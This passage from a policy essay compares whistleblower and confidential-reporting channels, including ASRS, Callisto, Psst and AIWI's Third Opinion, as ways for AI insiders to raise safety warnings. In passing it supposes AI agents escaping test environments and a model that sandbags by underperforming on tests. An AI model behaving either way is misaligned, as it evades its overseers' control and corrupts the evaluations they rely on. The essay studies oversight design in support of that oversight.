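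The lawyers said an allegation of a crime by a government official should go to the Justice Department instead, and the department had referred the complaint to its Criminal Division. But according to the lawyers' own summary, the employee had heard that Trump wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet the attorney general, William Barr, who ran the department. A department is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer when its head appears in the complaint, even if its lawyers act in good faith.

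### From Atkinson to the public

Maguire could withhold the complaint, but he couldn't stop Atkinson from telling Congress that it existed. Atkinson wrote to the intelligence committees on September 9, a week after the deadline. The next day the House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, demanded the complaint, citing the legal duty to forward it (Schiff, 2019). On September 13, the director's office defended its decision in a letter to both committees. It gave essentially the Justice Department's reason, that the complaint didn't concern the conduct of anyone in the intelligence community (ODNI, 2019).

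Atkinson wrote again on September 17, explaining that the law that created his office provides for telling Congress about differences with the director that he can't resolve (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community). He described an "impasse" with Maguire, according to TribLive (2019), but said he believed Maguire was acting in good faith.

Schiff released both letters on September 19. By then the Washington Post had reported that the complaint involved a promise Trump had made to a foreign leader, according to PBS's *Read what the inspector general said about the urgent whistleblower concern* (2019). A redacted version of the complaint came out on September 25, according to McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three House Republicans who criticised Atkinson for accepting a complaint without firsthand evidence. The Justice Department published an unclassified version of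 its opinion the same day.

Atkinson's first letter resembles the public warning that Saunders wanted from an independent expert body, except that it went to Congress. In it, Atkinson told the committees that they were missing something and whom to ask for it, without disclosing the classified evidence.

### What the deadlines changed

The SEC had no deadline for acting on Markopolos's complaints about Madoff, so five years could pass between his first submission and his third without anyone breaking a rule. In 2019, Maguire had to either forward the complaint by September 2 or explain why the law didn't require him to. He didn't forward it by then, but because there was a deadline, others could treat his silence as a decision and challenge it.

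A deadline would probably have helped less in the Madoff case. The SEC's examiners could have met it by reporting that they had questioned him and accepted his answers. The European deadlines have the same weakness if nobody checks the quality of the response.

The second reader was at least as important in 2019. Atkinson had already judged the complaint when Maguire stopped it. He didn't need Maguire's permission to write to Congress, and the law gave him a reason to. The Boston office was also convinced by the complaint it received, but it wasn't expected to report a disagreement with New York to anyone outside the SEC.

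Politics also helped, because Schiff was a Democrat with a strong interest in a complaint about a Republican president. A chairman from the president's own party might have asked for it less forcefully, or accepted the Justice Department's explanation. Acting independently can also put an inspector general's job at risk. Trump removed Atkinson as inspector general in April 2020, after the House had impeached the president over Ukraine and the Senate had acquitted him. An inspector general who expects to lose his job may be slower to write the first letter to Congress.

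The argument over definitions could easily recur with AI. An official could decide that a warning falls below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, or that no authority has jurisdiction, and dismiss it without checking whether the researcher's test was right. California's attorney general could at least send the Legislature any warnings he finds credible but can't act on, though he has no deadline for doing so.

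### The selection problem

Refused warnings usually become famous only when they later prove right, as the complaints about Madoff did. His case can therefore make confidential review look more hopeless than it is. If he had been honest, the SEC would have been right to refuse the complaints, and Kotz would never have investigated the refusals.

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 warnings, of which 200 are sound. Like the reviewer in the earlier example, it passes 80% of the sound warnings and 20% of the unsound ones, so it refuses 40 sound warnings and 640 unsound ones. About 94% of its refusals are right. If half of the 40 refused sound warnings are followed by disasters that make the refusals public, the public hears about 20 refusals, all of them wrong.

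A reviewer that refused all 1,000 warnings would be far worse, but the public would get a similar impression. People would hear about 100 refusals, and again all of them would be wrong. They could learn little about the reviewer from the larger number of scandals unless they also knew how many warnings it received. Some refused warnings are sound but never become known, because the harm hasn't happened yet or nobody has traced its cause. Famous cases therefore undercount a reviewer's mistakes as well as its successes.

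The 2019 complaint is a selected case for a different reason. The public learned of it because Atkinson objected to the veto, and might never have heard of a veto that an earlier inspector general quietly accepted. However, Atkinson wrote that Maguire's decision seemed inconsistent with past practice, according to TribLive, which suggests that such vetoes had been rare. The case also doesn't show how often the channel rightly stops a bad complaint, because Atkinson read the law as not allowing it to stop any.

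Individual cases are still useful for showing how a review can fail. The SEC could learn from the Madoff case alone that two of its offices shouldn't examine the same firm without knowing it. But to learn how often it is right, a regulator has to look at refusals that nobody has complained about. It could draw 200 at random from the 680 in the example and give them to new reviewers who don't know why the original reviewers refused them. About twelve of the 200 would be sound warnings, and the regulator could act on any that the reviewers found before the harm occurred. Kotz recommended recording who dropped each tip and why, and that record would help the regulator trace the cause of each mistake.

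## Independent bodies that pool reports

The SEC had warnings about Madoff from four sources and never put them together. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has done that kind of work for American aviation since 1976. It collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from people throughout the industry, compares them, and alerts whoever can fix the problem.

The system began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia on December 1, 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*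 (2026).

AI developers could easily fail to learn from each other's near misses. If an AI agent gets out of a test environment at one company and does no harm, the engineers there may fix the fault and tell nobody. Another company with a similar test environment would then learn about the fault only when its own agent escaped.

### Why NASA runs it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences for their mistakes, and it recognised that this enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which does research and has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* notes that NASA also wanted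 the reports for its own research on human error. The FAA helps pay for the system but never sees who filed an ordinary report.

An attorney general who invites warnings from AI insiders faces the same problem the FAA originally had if those insiders took part in what they are reporting. An engineer who helped build an unsafe test environment might hesitate to describe it to a prosecutor, even if the prosecutor is pursuing only her employer.

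### From a report to an alert

Anyone can file a report. Of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, just over half came from airline and air-taxi pilots. Private pilots and flight attendants sent most of the rest, along with a few hundred each from controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. NASA says the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000, compared with about 400 in the early days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens next:

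1. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still in it.
2. If a report describes a hazard, the analysts can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation with the authority to correct it.
3. The analysts bring together all the reports on the same event in a single record.
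4. They choose some reports for closer study, and may telephone a reporter to clarify what happened.
5. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved. It sends the reporter the strip of the form that carries her name, stamped with the date as proof that she filed, and destroys the original report.
6. The finished record goes into a public database, which anyone can search. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that get this far at under 20%.

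NASA can merge reports and ask questions because it briefly knows who filed each one. The people who file have to trust NASA during that time. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached their confidentiality.

Many alerts concern small faults that are easy to check. In 2023, one alert led an FAA office to discover that a published chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern. The office said it would correct the charts by October. After another alert, an airport found that a controller had given a crew the wrong taxi instructions. NASA can't order corrections, so it relies on the recipients of its alerts to cooperate. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026, or about one for every 250 reports it received.

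### Immunity for honest mistakes

Pilots also file because reporting can spare them a penalty. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. And she must prove, with the stamped strip, that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

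Outside the excluded cases, the FAA can't use the report itself against her, but it can still act on what it learns elsewhere.

Unlike whistleblower protection, which protects people who report mistakes from their employers, this immunity limits what the regulator does to someone who made a mistake. An AI engineer who accidentally left a test agent connected to the internet would benefit from an immunity like the FAA's. The researcher with the bioweapon result has broken no rule, so she needs protection from her employer instead. A manager who knowingly released her model would get no immunity for reporting it, because his act was deliberate.

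### What the reports can prove

NASA states in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify reports. The FAA warns users of the database that flight recorders show even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people report to make themselves look less culpable, though the FAA thinks this is becoming rarer. Many people never report at all, and willingness to report varies across the industry.

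The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends but recommends them for finding hazards. If reports of escaped AI agents doubled in a year, the cause might be more escapes or more trust in the reporting system. A single report could still reveal a fault that ten companies share.

NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented, but it credits the system with considerable influence on a 1981 rule that bars pilots from nonessential tasks during critical parts of a flight. Railways, hospitals and fire services have since built similar systems, which suggests that the design can work outside aviation.

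An AI version of ASRS would receive far fewer reports. At one alert for every 250 reports, a body that received fifty reports a year would issue an alert every five years. It would have to investigate reports one by one, which ASRS mostly doesn't do. Removing names would also protect people less, because thousands of airline pilots may use the same confusing chart, but only a few people run any one AI test.

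A central body could get more reports by copying another feature of ASRS. The FAA allows companies to send NASA copies of reports from their own internal systems. If AI developers sent the central body copies of reports to their hotlines, it could notice that staff at three companies had described the same fault, and no insider would have to go outside her company. But the body would see only what the companies chose to send, so insiders would still need a direct route for complaints about their managers.

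### Keeping a report sealed until another arrives

NASA's analysts read every report as soon as it comes in, whereas an information escrow holds a report unread or unused until some condition is met, usually the arrival of a matching report. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) uses the example of sexual harassment. A victim deposits a complaint with a trusted intermediary and tells it to notify the authorities only if at least one more person accuses the same individual. The paper also covers whistleblowing inside companies and governments.

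The escrow is meant to reduce what Ayres and Unkovic call the first-mover disadvantage. The first person to accuse someone takes most of the risk, so everyone may wait for somebody else to go first. In the earlier example of ten insiders, fear of exposure nearly halved the share of sound warnings that passed a two-report rule. An escrow could recover much of that loss, because an employer wouldn't learn about a report that had no match.

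Callisto, a nonprofit that helps survivors of sexual assault at American colleges, has put the idea into practice. A survivor enters an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number, email address or social media account. According to Callisto's *Connecting Survivors*, an encrypted system checks whether anyone else has entered the same identifier. If so, Callisto contacts both survivors, and its counsellors can explain their legal options.

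Callisto doesn't notify a college or the police, even after a match, so the survivors still decide whether to report. This gives them more control than the automatic version, but it also means that a sound complaint may go unreported. If each of two matched survivors has an 80% chance of agreeing to report, independently of the other, and neither will report alone, 36% of matches lead to no report.

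Callisto reports that 15% of the entries survivors submitted for matching in a two-year pilot found a match. Some matches involved more than two people or people at different colleges, who would probably never have found each other otherwise. The other 85% are hard to interpret, because the perpetrator may have had no other victim, the other victims may never have heard of Callisto, or two victims may have entered different phone numbers for the same man. Since the autumn of 2023 the service has been open to every American college, which should make matches more likely. Callisto's *Our Impact* also reports that 75% of users felt better emotionally after using it. None of these figures measures how often a match led to a complaint, or whether the complaint succeeded.

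### An escrow for technology workers

Psst, another nonprofit, offers an escrow to people who work in technology and government. They can talk to one of its lawyers immediately for free, or deposit their information in a digital safe and wait for a match. If one appears, the lawyers ask the depositors whether they want advice on going forward together, as AIWI explains in its directory of support organisations. The group might then approach a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

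Psst's staff matched deposits themselves when Semafor wrote about the organization. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that she would like a secure language model to do the matching, so that no person reads a deposit until a second one matches it. This would protect depositors from a careless or dishonest Psst employee, but nobody would read an urgent warning that had no match.

Matching AI warnings is harder than matching reports to Callisto. Two survivors can enter the same phone number, but one researcher might write that a model "sandbags" (deliberately underperforms on a test) and another that its scores on dangerous tasks are oddly low. A person who understands the subject would connect the two reports, but a search for identical words would miss the link. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from ASML, a Harvard laboratory that built tools for the safe, describes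 grouping reports by company. That is easy to do, but two reports about a large developer may be unrelated.

A company could also abuse the safe. It might ask a loyal employee to deposit a false warning, hoping for a match that would reveal who else has complained. Checking that depositors work at the company wouldn't catch her. Psst's lawyers could reduce the danger by interviewing each depositor separately before telling them anything about each other.

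### When few people know

An escrow works badly if only a few insiders have seen the danger. In the table, each insider again has a 30% chance of reporting a sound warning, and a reviewer accepts 80% of those it receives. The last column shows a mixed design in which two matching reports lead to action, while a lone report goes to the reviewer after a deadline.

| Insiders who know | Escrow needing two reports | One reviewer | Escrow with a deadline |
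|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 22% | 53% | 57% |
| 5 | 47% | 67% | 76% |
| 10 | 85% | 78% | 95% |

With three insiders, the pure escrow lets through less than half as many sound warnings as the reviewer does. The deadline corrects this while letting through only about 3% of unsound warnings. With ten insiders, the deadline raises false alarms from 9% to 15%, so a large team might do better with the pure escrow if most warnings are unsound. An insider should be able to choose the deadline when she makes her deposit, because she has some idea of how many colleagues saw what she saw.

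Waiting for a match also takes time. Suppose two researchers know of a danger six weeks before a release, and each deposits her report at a random time in that period. On average, the second report arrives after four weeks, leaving two weeks to check the evidence and persuade someone to act. This kind of warning therefore needs a deadline that falls before the release. The insider also needs a way to open her report early if the company brings the release forward.

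### Third Opinion

AIWI's Third Opinion service pools expert judgments instead of reports. It is for insiders who have seen something worrying but aren't sure it matters. They ask outside experts a general question, without revealing confidential information, and use the answers to decide what to do. *Launching Third Opinion*, the announcement of the service, says that it isn't a whistleblowing channel.

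AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process. The insider submits her question through an anonymous form accessible only over Tor, a network that hides a user's location. AIWI's staff help her rewrite the question, usually in an anonymous call, so that it identifies neither her nor her employer. Together they choose experts with no meaningful connection to the company. The experts agree to keep the question confidential before they see it, and AIWI passes answers and follow-up questions back and forth. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity, and can refer the insider to a support organisation where she can speak under legal privilege.

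AIWI gives the example of Tom, who worries that his company doesn't publish its safety evaluations. He first wants to ask whether his lab should publish them. With AIWI's help, he instead asks what should determine whether a lab publishes, and what other labs have done. Three researchers answer over about three weeks, and he uses their answers to argue for a change in policy.

The service suits Tom's question because experts can answer it without knowing any secrets. It would help the bioweapon researcher less. Experts could tell her which kinds of advice would significantly help a novice and which are in any textbook, but not whether her model's answer was correct, because she can't show it to them. AIWI asks insiders to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and trying to guess who sent it. If the danger were unusual, she would have to leave out more detail to avoid being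 identified, and the experts would have less information to work with.

Even so, good advice could prevent many false alarms before they reach a reviewer. Suppose any of the ten insiders in the example can publish, and expert answers persuade half of those with an unsound warning to drop it but wrongly reassure a tenth of those with a sound one. The share of unsound warnings that are published would fall from 40% to 22%, and the share of sound ones only from 97% to 96%. This assumes that each insider consults different experts. If all ten heard the same mistaken answer, they might all stay silent.

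Third Opinion can't easily pool what insiders know. Two people at the same company might ask about the same danger, but AIWI helps each of them remove the details that would show this. It also promises never to act on a question without the sender's consent. An insider who learns from the experts that her concern is serious still has to find someone to report it to.

AIWI was still offering the service in July 2026. There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used it or what they did afterwards, so it can only be judged by its design. AIWI could publish a yearly count of questions and the share that experts found serious without exposing anyone.

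### Safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their staff could judge the bioweapon result much better than most attorneys general could. Both bodies also work with several developers, so they could notice when warnings from different companies match.

It is less clear whether an insider could safely write to them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a covered employee in California could argue that it is a "federal authority" under SB 53. She could also rely on the state's older statute if she is reporting a violation of law. Grassley's federal bill might not help her, because a body that tests models without regulating them may not count as a regulatory or law enforcement agency.

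British whistleblower law covers dangers to health and safety even when nobody has broken the law. Reports outside the company are most easily protected if the recipient is on an official list of prescribed bodies. An employee of Google DeepMind in London should check whether the current list includes the institute before sending it anything. A colleague in California couldn't rely on SB 53 for protection when reporting to the British government.

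A more basic difficulty is that both bodies have relied largely on developers to voluntarily give them access to unreleased models. Suppose an employee tells one institute that her company gave it a safer version of a model than the one staff use. If the institute confronts the company, it may lose access to the next model and the chance to find dangers that no insider has reported, but if it says nothing, it suppresses a sound warning. This gives the institute an incentive to doubt whatever its sources say about a cooperative company.

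The FAA had the opposite problem. Its power to punish discouraged the people whose reports it needed, so it had another agency receive them. A government could likewise let a separate office take warnings from AI staff and ask the institute only for a technical opinion. The company might still guess where the question came from. A legal right to inspect models, like the one the European Commission gained in August 2026, would help more, because a company couldn't respond to an awkward question by withdrawing its cooperation.

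### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could be an excellent person to receive safety disclosures. She would understand the tests, could look at the records behind them, and might hear the same worry from several teams. An employee could talk to her without attracting attention, since talking to staff would be part of her job.

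But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't make them protected recipients, and an employee who confides in an evaluator could end up in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. The companies could prevent this by stating in writing that staff may share any safety information with the embedded evaluators, that managers may not ask staff what they shared, and that the permission can't be withdrawn retroactively.

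The evaluators would also need the right to pass warnings to the board or a regulator without the company's consent. If their contract requires that consent, the company can block every warning they hear. Evaluators who have this right may still use it cautiously if the company can dismiss them at will or if they hope for another contract. Fixed terms and payment from a common fund would make them more independent.

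### An ombudsperson

An AI ombudsperson, an official who takes complaints from staff at any developer, could fill the gap between these bodies. The official wouldn't depend on one company's permission, as an embedded evaluator does, or need companies' goodwill for other work, as a safety institute does. A single office could also keep every report in one place, as NASA does, and question the senders before removing their names.

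Legal protection for insiders who report to an ombudsperson would depend on how the office was set up. A federal ombudsperson would probably count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, although an express provision would be much safer. A private ombudsperson appointed by the industry would have no such status, and insiders would depend on their employers' promises not to retaliate.

Ombudspersons can usually investigate and recommend but can't compel anyone, so this one would be as reliant on other people's cooperation as NASA is. Michael Atkinson had no power to force the release of the Ukraine complaint either, but he could tell Congress that he had reached an impasse. An AI ombudsperson with the same right could tell legislators that several insiders had described a serious danger and that the company had refused to let anyone check it. The details could stay confidential, and the company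 would have to explain its refusal to legislators, who can issue a subpoena.
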